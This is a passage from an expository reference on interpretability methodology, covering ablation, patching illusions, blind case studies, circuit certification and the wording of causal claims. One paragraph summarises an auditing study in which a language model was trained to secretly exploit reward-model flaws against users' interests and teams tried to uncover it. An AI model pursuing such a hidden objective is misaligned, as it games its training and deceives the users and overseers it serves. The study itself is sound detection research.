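- Ablating the connections between heads gave higher scores than ablating whole heads. The median was well over 100% in the version that best matches the original hypothesis.
- Replacing activations with those from another sentence tended to give lower scores than replacing them with an average.
- Ablating heads at every token position gave lower scores than sparing the positions where the circuit is supposed to operate.
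- Averaging over more three-name sentences gave higher scores.

The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing. For example, if the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2, averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gave the lower figure for their circuit.

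The example also shows how an average can hide poor fits. The circuit is far too weak on one prompt and far too strong on the other, yet the average of 80% looks good. Miller and colleagues found that scores vary widely across real prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A percentage can become this large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

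Some of the disagreement between ablation methods is legitimate because the methods test different things. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including the information that a name should come next, so it tests how the model completes the sentence with the right name. Mean ablation leaves that information in place, so it tests how the model chooses between the names once it is going to produce one. An author should decide which of these the case study is about, choose the ablation to match, and report how the score changes under at least one other method.

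### How patching can create a mechanism

After finding which heads carry a signal, a researcher may want to know which direction in the activations represents it. They can patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how such a patch can mislead, as it did in the two-coordinate example near the start of this reference.

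They demonstrate it with a network that simply outputs its input. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$$

Only the third unit both varies with the input and affects the output. The first is *disconnected*, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if something changed it.

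Suppose the input is 3 and we patch in a value from a run with input 5, along the diagonal direction that combines the first two units equally.

1. The original hidden values are (3, 0, 3), and those from the other run are (5, 0, 5).
2. Along the diagonal the two runs differ, but only because the disconnected unit differs.
3. The patch makes up this difference by moving the activation along the diagonal, which adds 1 to each of the first two units. The hidden values become (4, 1, 3).
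4. The change in the disconnected unit does nothing. The dormant unit is now active, and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

The patch has activated a route that the network never uses on its own. The diagonal appears to carry the input because the output is what the network would have produced for an input of 5.

Real networks have many dimensions in which this can happen. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers and combines them into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues searched for the IOI position signal in the MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution. Their method adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect. They repeated the search in the *residual stream*, the running total that all components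 read from and add to.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model now scores "John" above "Mary" on average. The MLP direction's effect is less impressive when compared with the rows around it. Patching the whole layer slightly shifted the output toward "Mary", and removing the part of the MLP direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of the direction's effect. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal.

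Anyone who patches a direction can run these comparisons with little effort by also patching the whole component, then removing the disconnected part and patching again. If the effect remains, the illusion is unlikely to explain it.

One possible objection is that the layer really contains two signals that normally cancel out, and the patch reveals something real by changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would then contain such a pair, which they find implausible. They also concede that the labels in their three-unit network are partly arbitrary, because a different choice of coordinates swaps the roles of the real and illusory directions. The evidence from GPT-2 small therefore matters more than the toy example.

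### Blinding the investigator

Someone who has read the texts that activate a feature already has a theory about what it responds to, and will tend to look for a circuit that fits. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this with "blind case studies", in which they had to work out what a feature responds to from the circuit that produces it before they could read the texts.

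They used a *transcoder*, a relative of the SAE. An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder is trained to compute an MLP layer's output from its input through a few active features. Researchers can then calculate from the weights how strongly one feature feeds into another, and which vocabulary words would most activate an early feature.

Dunefsky and colleagues chose nine features at random from one layer of GPT-2 small. They could see which features were active on a text but not its words, and they could refer to the text only by its number in the dataset. They could also use anything calculated from the weights alone.

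To interpret one feature, researchers started with token 37 of text 5,701. The strongest contributions at that token came from features whose weights pointed to semicolons. Features at earlier tokens pointed to an opening bracket, surnames and years. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations and checked a second text. They then looked at the texts that activated the feature most, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

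The rules had a loophole. Features in the first layer mostly respond to single words, so a list of the active ones nearly gives away the text. In seven of the nine studies, Dunefsky and colleagues therefore also banned information about which first-layer features were active. They rated five of the nine guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. The misses are informative:

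| Guess | What the feature responded to | Their rating |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| Phrases about not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal language | Such phrases in general | Mostly a success |
| "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects, including chemistry and economics | Failure |
| Phrases like "with a total estimated..." | A broader pattern of local context | Failure |

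For the last feature, many of the most activating texts matched the guess, but texts with weaker activations looked quite different. Without blinding, a researcher could easily have read only the top texts and concluded that the guess was right.

The results support the method, but nine features are too few to establish a success rate. Five clear successes out of nine are consistent with a true rate from about 21% to 86%. One of the five was the guess that a feature is "largely uninterpretable" and sometimes responds to Cyrillic text, and a guess like that is hard to get wrong. The people who made the guesses also rated them. A stricter version would give someone else the texts, the guess, and guesses about other features, and ask which guess fits the texts.

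Working from the weights can also reveal activity that the top texts don't show. In an earlier case study of a one-layer model, the texts that most activated an SAE feature suggested that it responded to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, as in computer code. The researchers then used the weights to predict which tokens should activate it, and found that it also responded to ह, a Hindi character. For another feature, their approximation suggested that attention played no part, and they had reason to doubt this only because ablation suggested that it did. They also wrote up every feature they started on, so readers knew how many they had tried.

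### Tests with a planted answer

Blinding prevents investigators from fitting their explanation to the texts, but someone still has to decide whether the explanation is right. If researchers build the mechanism themselves, they can check the explanation against it, which makes the test a positive control for the whole investigation.

The simplest kind of case study uses a network compiled directly from a short program, with no training. Miller and colleagues studied one that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". Even here, the right circuit depended on how they tested each connection. One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of a given length. Setting it to zero breaks the network, but replacing it with its value from another input of the same length changes nothing, so it belongs in the circuit only under the first test.

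Earlier researchers defined the correct circuit by setting connections to zero, but then tested three automatic search methods that replace connections' values with values from other inputs, or approximate doing so. All three failed to recover the full circuit. When Miller and colleagues matched the definition to the search and applied all three methods to connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly. A reference circuit can therefore be the wrong standard for a test even when nobody doubts how the network works.

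*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), from Anthropic, built a case study with a known answer in a realistic language model. The researchers trained the model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in reward models, the automated graders used in training, even when this made its answers worse for users. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and didn't find the objective.

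This is much better evidence than a persuasive account of a model whose real objective nobody knows, but it doesn't isolate the value of interpretability, because the successful teams also had the training data. Separating the two would take one team with the weights but no data, and another with the data but no weights. More teams would also help. If three out of four teams were going to succeed regardless of access, the restricted team would still have a one in four chance of being the one that failed.

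More recent investigations may use AI agents, which may remember a published answer instead of discovering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes GPT-5 describing the IOI circuit, including the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the numbers of specific heads. GPT-5 says these heads were reported in earlier work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic. A fair test needs a mechanism that nobody has described in print, such as a newly compiled program or a newly trained objective.

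### When a case study is only a long illustration

A long study with diagrams and a name for each component may still offer little more evidence than a single shaded page.

The clearest sign of a weak case study is that no result could have counted against its explanation. This happens when researchers form their hypothesis on a few prompts and run all their experiments on the same ones, or when the paper mentions no rival explanation. The experiment that separated the position signal from the identity signal was a real test because either signal alone could have explained the behavior.

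Another sign is that the lines of evidence are not independent. If an attention diagram, a heat map and a patching score all come from the same three prompts, and those prompts are unusual, all three results will mislead in the same way.

A component's name can also be mistaken for evidence of what it does. Once a diagram labels a head "name mover", it is easy to read every later result as name moving. A useful check is whether the argument still holds when the label is replaced with "head 9.9". Wang and colleagues' copying test passes because it measures how often the head would copy a name and compares that rate with an average head's.

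Finally, a case study in which everything fits should raise suspicion. Wang and colleagues reported a completeness gap of 3.09, heads that contribute almost nothing, and MLP layers they couldn't explain. Dunefsky and colleagues reported both of their failures. An author whose draft has no failed prompts and leaves nothing unexplained should look for failures and gaps, or else call the example an illustration.

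## How far a case study's conclusion reaches

A case study supports a conclusion about one model, one behaviour and the texts the researchers tried. Authors and readers often extend the conclusion in one of four directions, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Extension | Example for the quotation feature | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Other inputs | From news reports to legal texts | The same interventions on the new texts, since the model may get the right answer there by another route |
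| Other training runs | The same design, trained again from a different random start | Several new networks, and a test on each that could reveal a different mechanism |
| Other models | A larger model, or one from another company | A new search in each model, since "head 9.9" means nothing outside the model it came from |
| Other behaviours | From closing quotations to closing brackets | Interventions on the same components during the new behaviour, with an unrelated behaviour for comparison |

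The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small shows why a model's correct answers on new inputs aren't enough to extend an explanation to those inputs. When both names are repeated, the proposed procedure favors neither name, yet the model still ranked the correct one higher more than three-quarters of the time. It must have used something the procedure leaves out, and identifying that would require patching on the altered prompts.

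### The group-operation dispute

Researchers have disagreed about what a case study found even when the networks were tiny and the task was fully understood. The task is to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a fixed number of items. For example, if five cards are in the order 1 2 3 4 5, swapping the first and third cards and then reversing the row gives 5 4 1 2 3, which is itself one of the 120 permutations of five cards. The network receives two permutations and has to name the permutation that results from doing one after the other. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a *group*, and this one is $S_5$. The networks have one hidden layer of neurons, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative.

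Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign every permutation $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Such an assignment is a *representation*. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert the two inputs into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
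2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each candidate answer $c$ by multiplying $\rho(ab)$ by the matrix that undoes $c$ and adding up the diagonal of the result.

The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. For the representation that mattered most in the paper's main network, the score equals the number of cards that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place, minus one. So the right answer scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2.

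Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, proposed that each neuron instead tests a simple fact about the result, such as whether the first card ends up in fifth place. The 24 permutations for which this is true form a *coset*, one of the equal blocks into which a group can be divided. Suppose the first permutation moves the first card to place $k$, and the second moves whatever is in place $m$ to fifth place. The first card ends up fifth only if $k = m$. To test this, the neuron gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracts the value of $k$ from the value of $m$:

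- If $k = 2$ and $m = 2$, the result is 2 − 2 = 0, so the card ends up fifth.
- If $k = 2$ and $m = 1$, the result is 4 − 2 = 2. The neuron is active, so the card ends up somewhere else.
- If $k = 2$ and $m = 4$, the result is −2 − 2 = −4. The neuron outputs zero, as if the places had matched, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed.

There are 25 facts of this kind, one for each card and place, and together they identify the permutation.

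Both sides had evidence that looked strong. In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two patterns predicted by the matrix algorithm explained 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. Removing the part of the activations that matched $\rho(ab)$ made the network perform worse than random guessing, while removing the parts that matched $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ did not hurt its performance. Chughtai and colleagues found similar patterns in seven groups and two architectures, with four training runs of each.

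Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and found that most neurons were nearly constant on each coset. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the neurons work by cancellation. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers.

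This evidence couldn't distinguish the explanations because both predict most of it. A network that counts the facts shared by $ab$ and $c$ gives 5 points to the right answer and 3 to an answer with two cards swapped. These are the matrix scores plus one, so the outputs look the same under either algorithm. The ablations don't help much either, because largely the same weights are important under both explanations.

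The interventions seemed more specific, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on a network where they knew the coset explanation couldn't hold, and the results went in the same direction as before. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, the fact that it passed them supported it only weakly.

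Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier studies had missed. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves, much as turning or reflecting a tetrahedron rearranges its corners. For $S_5$, the simplest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron compares two vectors from the set along a fixed direction. Such a neuron fits a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Conversely, any function with both properties must have this structure.

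The new explanation also accounts for why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of $S_5$ much more often than another of the same dimension. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one. A circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so it needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and at least 100 for the rare one.

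Lan and colleagues blame the conflict on inconsistent methods, but Stander and colleagues had copied the earlier experimental setup. More likely, both explanations were incomplete. Each described individual neurons correctly but didn't fully explain how they combine.

### What the verified accuracy bounds added

If an explanation is right, it should make it possible to prove that a network is accurate without trying every input. Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a test:

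1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate how far the idealised network scores the right answer above the best wrong one. Under their explanation this margin is the same for every pair of inputs, so one run is enough.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's comparisons between answers can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin exceeds that limit. The real network must get all of them right.

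If the margin is 10 and the limit is 7, for example, the right answer still leads by at least 3.

Testing 100 networks trained on $S_5$ on all 14,400 input pairs took 2.20 seconds per network and showed that they were 100% accurate. The proof based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The proof based on cosets gave no accuracy guarantee for any network.

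The 50.4% average combines guarantees close to 100% for about half the networks with guarantees of zero for the rest. Inspection showed that 45 of the 100 networks did not match the explanation. For example, some had no neurons for certain pairs of vectors. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7%. The earlier tests would not have revealed these differences, because all 100 networks had both properties that the earlier studies reported.

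A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of zero is only weak evidence against one, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves judgement. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the coset proof may have been too pessimistic.

### Clocks and pizzas

A small change in a network's design can change the algorithm it learns. The best-known example is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small network that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, and found that it placed the numbers on a circle and added their angles. On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 10 + 3 becomes 300° + 90° = 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, and the answer is 1.

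Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm, and found that similar networks often use another one. The pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can tell the sum from the line. The two algorithms score a candidate answer $c$ as

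$$\text{clock} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$\text{pizza} = \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, here 30°. The extra factor in the pizza score shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle:

| Sum on a twelve-hour clock | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
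| 11 + 2 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm can't solve 10 + 4 because the midpoint of the two numbers is the centre of the circle, which is also the midpoint for 9 + 3, where the answer is 12. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when it had three.

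"The Clock and the Pizza" compared both formulas with this network's outputs after isolating a circle. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, and the clock formula about 75%. Someone who knew only the clock algorithm could easily have taken 75% for a decent fit with some noise.

Zhong and colleagues' clock network had ordinary attention heads, while the heads in their pizza network gave every token the same fixed weight. When they increased the strength of attention from the pizza setting to the clock setting, one-layer networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher strength. Many networks used neither method. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in a circle, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. These percentages depend on the settings they sampled, so they don't measure how common circles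 are in ordinary networks. But they rule out the claim that networks in general learn modular addition by adding angles.

A more abstract description may still apply to both algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats clock and pizza networks as variants of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For instance, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. In the networks, each cluster of neurons narrows down the answer, and the outputs combine information from the clusters. The paper's evidence includes plots that show the same pattern in neurons from a clock network and from one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks.

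The broader description covers more networks because it leaves out the steps on which they differ, so it predicts less about any one of them. For example, it doesn't predict which sums are hard for a pizza network. Chughtai and colleagues made a similar distinction for permutations. They concluded that all their networks used the same general algorithm, but that the number and choice of representations learned varied across 50 training runs on the same task.

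### How many training runs are enough

Five training runs that all agree support only the claim that more than 55% of such runs would agree, by the formula for successes with no failures. For four runs, the number Chughtai and colleagues used for each group and architecture, the figure is 47%.

The networks that Wu and colleagues trained show how misleading five runs can be. Their explanation fitted 55 of 100. If that is the true rate, the chance that five new networks all fit is

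$$0.55^5 \approx 0.05$$

One in twenty researchers who trained five networks would find that the explanation held for all five, and would have no evidence that it fails for nearly half of such networks.

More runs help only if the test can detect a different mechanism. All 100 networks fitted a single representation and were constant on cosets, so we can be 95% confident that more than 97% of networks trained this way have these properties. But 45 of the 100 did not fit the fuller explanation. A paper that reports agreement between runs should therefore specify whether they agreed in accuracy, in a pattern in the activations or in the whole mechanism.

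### The indirect-object circuit in other models

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the heads that carry the answer to the indirect-object task in six language models. One was GPT-2 small, and the other five had the same architecture and came from another project, which trained them with a single recipe but different random seeds. All six were at least 98.9% accurate.

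The test is activation patching between two prompts that repeat different names and so have different right answers. The researchers patch a set of heads at the last token, and the patch succeeds if the model then prefers the other prompt's answer. The *circuit size* is the number of heads in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90% of the time.

GPT-2 small needed three heads, while each of the other five models needed two. The agreement among those five again supports only the claim that at least 55% of models trained with that recipe need two heads. When He and colleagues raised the threshold to 95%, some but not all of the five needed three heads. In one of them, the circuit went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 97%.

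These circuits are much smaller than the 26 heads in the original study because they show only which heads carry the answer at the last token, not how the model worked it out. A difference in circuit size is weaker evidence of a different mechanism than the difference between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. If the best pair of heads succeeds 90.1% of the time in one model and 89.9% in another, a 90% cutoff will produce circuits of different sizes even though the models may work almost identically.

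### What a finite experiment can certify

He and colleagues also asked how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. Their answer depends on the *information distance* between the real network and the networks for which the claim is false:

$$D^* = \max_{w} \, \min_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a \, \mathrm{KL}\left(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the real network, $\theta'$ is a network that would make the claim false, and $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on intervention $a$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average evidence one trial provides for the real network over the alternative. The minimum corresponds to the alternative that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum corresponds to the best way to divide the trials.

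If $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable chance of asserting a false claim, a method that is sure to confirm a true one needs on average at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain pair of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 95%. The hardest alternative to rule out is a rate of exactly 90%. This gives $D^* \approx 0.0167$, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ the minimum is about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, $D^*$ falls to about 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. The gap is five times smaller and the cost is nearly thirty times higher, because close to the threshold the cost grows with roughly the inverse square of the gap.

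If two explanations predict the same results in an experiment, no number of trials can distinguish them. For example, a clock network and a pizza network both always add correctly, so an experiment that records only their final answers cannot show which is which.

He and colleagues then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on tasks involving indirect objects, capital cities and multiple-choice questions, though not every model did all three. For each combination of model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and ran a pilot. Before the main test, they registered claims such as "at most three heads are enough" and predicted how many interventions each would need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified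 claims.

The 220 out of 223 result covers only claims that already looked true in the pilot and that the researchers expected to have the resources to test, so it isn't a success rate for circuit claims in general. The accurate predictions of the resources needed are more impressive, since the researchers could easily have got them wrong.

Showing that a set of heads is enough took far less work than showing that no smaller set is, which meant ruling out every smaller set. In the cases where the researchers managed both, they knew the exact circuit size. For capital cities, it was two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Matching sizes on two tasks wouldn't show that a model uses the same mechanism for both, since the heads could be different.

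The method also guards against picking a lucky set of heads. In the six GPT-2 models, He and colleagues tried the common shortcut of testing every candidate set on the same batch of prompts and accepting the claim if any set passed. When the best set fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, the shortcut accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Their own method never did so in 3,600 audits.

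The guarantee assumes that the researchers draw prompts independently from a fixed source, so a certificate based on a few sentence templates doesn't cover text from a novel. It applies to a single trained model, so a model trained with another seed needs its own audit. The 5% error limit applies to each claim separately, so a long list of certified claims may include a few false ones.

A certificate also doesn't show whether the network works the same way without the intervention. In five models, He and colleagues certified that removing a single direction from the activations nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, and that adding one made the models refuse harmless requests. These results reliably describe what happens when someone changes the activations. But as the three-unit network showed, a patch can activate a route that a network never uses on its own, and more trials would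 only confirm the patch's effect.

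## How to word the claim

Reporting He and colleagues' result on refusals as "the direction controls refusal" or "the model encodes refusal in this direction" would claim more than the experiment supports, and someone who reads only the abstract would have no way to tell.

### Three levels of causal claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims into three levels, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence at one level can't support a claim at a higher one. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests (the numbers below are invented).

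A claim of *association* is about what occurs together. Suppose the model refuses 100 of 200 prompts. Of the 100 prompts with the highest activation along some direction, it refuses 90, and of the rest it refuses 10. The activation predicts refusal:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{activation}) \neq P(\text{refusal})$$

The researchers can write that a probe can decode refusal from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might detect words about weapons and separately cause both the activation the probe reads and the refusal.

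A claim about the *effect of an intervention* describes what happens on average when researchers set the activation themselves, written $P(\text{refusal} \mid do(\text{activation} = a))$. If adding the direction raises refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 95%, they can write that this intervention changes refusal on the prompts they tried. They haven't shown that they found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention works against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

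A *counterfactual* claim is about a single case, for example that if a certain activation had been different, the model would have refused a harmful prompt that it complied with. You can't tell from averages whether such a claim is true. Suppose the model refuses 60 of 100 prompts both before and after researchers ablate a head. The head may do nothing, or ablating it may have turned 15 refusals into answers and 15 answers into refusals.

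Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable in practice, partly because researchers have to specify what stays fixed. This seems too pessimistic for the simplest claims. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with the same random seed and change one activation. The rerun shows how that change affects the model's output on that prompt, but not what the model would have done "if it hadn't recognised the request as harmful", because the researcher would first have to know which activations amount to recognising harm.

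### "Encodes", "controls" and "the circuit"

| Test | Wording that goes too far | What the wording adds | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | "Layer 8 encodes whether the text is in a quotation" | The model uses this information | "A probe on layer 8 can tell whether the text is in a quotation with 92% accuracy" |
| Steering | "This direction controls refusal" | The direction affects little else, and the model uses it to decide | "Adding this direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 95%" |
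| Patching | "We found the circuit for closing quotations" | No other set of components would do | "Patching these three heads restored 83% of the preference for a closing mark" |

"Encodes" is ambiguous. Some people use it to mean only that a probe can decode a property from a representation, while others mean that the network stores the property there and relies on it, which no probe can show.

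"Controls" suggests a clean handle on one behaviour, and researchers can test that part of the claim. The survey by Barez and colleagues defines the *specificity* of an intervention as

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\text{effect on the target behaviour}|}{\text{sum of } |\text{effects}| \text{ on the target and control behaviours}}$$

Suppose steering raises refusals by 60 percentage points, lowers accuracy on factual questions by 30 and changes the rate of polite replies by 10. The specificity is 60/(60 + 30 + 10), or 0.6. The score depends on which control behaviours the researcher includes, so the paper should list them. Even a score near 1 doesn't show that the model uses the direction when nobody is steering it.

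"A circuit" is better wording than "the circuit", which implies that only one set of heads can produce the behaviour. Patching can show that some heads are sufficient to restore a behaviour, but other heads might do it too, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did.

Adding "may" doesn't solve the problem. "Layer 8 may encode quotation status" expresses less confidence in the same strong claim, and the reader still doesn't learn that the evidence comes from a probe.

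### How common the mismatch is

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They assigned one level to each claim's method and one to its wording. For example, activation patching counts as an intervention, while the phrase "the circuit" counts as counterfactual. A claim has a gap if its wording is at a higher level than its method.

Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. In 76 of them the wording was one level too high, and in 23 it was two levels too high, typically because a paper reported a probing result with a verb like "encodes". Circuit-discovery papers had the highest average rate, at 64%, and applied papers the lowest, at 35%. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't seem to be the cause.

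Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main annotations with some human oversight, and seven language models then classified the same claims independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording. The wording score was below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. When Claude Opus 4.5 classified the claims again through a fixed pipeline, its rate fell from 53.5% to 41.9%. Across the seven models, the rate ranged from 34% to 66%.

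So the study can't establish that more than half of the claims have a gap. The finding that every model identified a gap in at least a third of them is more reliable, but the models all followed the same disputable instructions. Those instructions class "encodes" as counterfactual, while the checklist for authors in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Many of the two-level gaps would disappear under the checklist's reading. It is also better to keep "encodes" out of a main claim, since even people studying the word closely read it both ways.

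Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that findings in the field are untrustworthy. The rate measures what a reader might wrongly conclude from a claim's wording, and a badly worded claim can still be true. For example, one of the papers they used to calibrate the annotators had gaps of one and two levels, yet several groups have replicated its findings.

### Validation is not identification

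A causal claim needs clearly stated assumptions as well as careful verbs. Suppose economists find that people who took a training course earn more than people who didn't. The difference measures the effect of the course only if the two groups would have earned about the same without it, which would be false if ambitious people were more likely to sign up. Measuring wages more precisely wouldn't fix the comparison. Economists call this the problem of *identification*, and they expect authors to state the assumptions that make the causal conclusion follow from the data.

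Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. Their slogan is "validation is not identification". A validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, describes what happened when researchers intervened. To conclude that the network normally works this way, they also have to assume, for instance, that the patch didn't activate a dormant route, as it does in the subspace-patching illusion.

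Steering with an SAE feature can show that the feature affects the output, but calling it one of "the model's features" also assumes that the SAE found the units the model uses. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues (2025) in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. If the features an SAE finds depend on its size, "a feature of this SAE" is the safer wording.

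Lin and Liu audited ten papers, including several of the best known in the field, to see whether authors state such assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. The coder judged that five papers used a validation score as causal support without separating the two, and that three more partly did so.

One person coded these papers, and Lin and Liu chose them deliberately, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. Even if none of ten randomly chosen papers had such a section, that would be consistent with up to 26% of papers having one.

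In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no section dedicated to assumptions. This adds very little, because they read only the abstracts and details such as the title and venue, which can't show whether the main text has such a section. The coders also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed their assumptions at all, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules, or abstracts too short to judge, would produce the same disagreement.

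Counting sections can also miss a test that a paper contains. In the indirect-object paper by Wang and colleagues, the worst-case search for completeness gaps was a falsifiability test, and they reported that the circuit failed it. The audit records no such test for this paper.

Lin and Liu propose that authors do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
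2. If it is causal, name the strategy for identifying the cause, such as activation patching under stated assumptions.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, run a test that could refute it, show how the conclusion changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusion changes if the key assumptions fail.

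For the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues would list three assumptions: the circuit includes every route the model uses for the task, patching doesn't activate a parallel route, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. Since the first is false, the fifth rule would require them to state the part of the claim that still holds, which is roughly that the circuit is faithful on average under mean ablation. This is narrower than claiming to have found the circuit, and the evidence for it is good.

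### Objections to stricter wording

Some researchers would reply that these phrases are only conventions. "The circuit" can mean the one found in that study, just as "the patient" in a medical report doesn't imply that only one patient exists. When Joshi and colleagues excused gaps that came only from a definite article or a conventional verb, the count fell by 12 from 99 and the rate dropped to 47%. They defend counting such phrases because people outside the field, who don't know the conventions, increasingly use these papers to make safety decisions.

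This is a strong reason to be strict in titles and abstracts. An author can define the term once in the body of a paper, for example "we write 'encodes' when a probe can decode the property", and then use it freely. The pilot would still have flagged such a paper because it took each phrase at face value.

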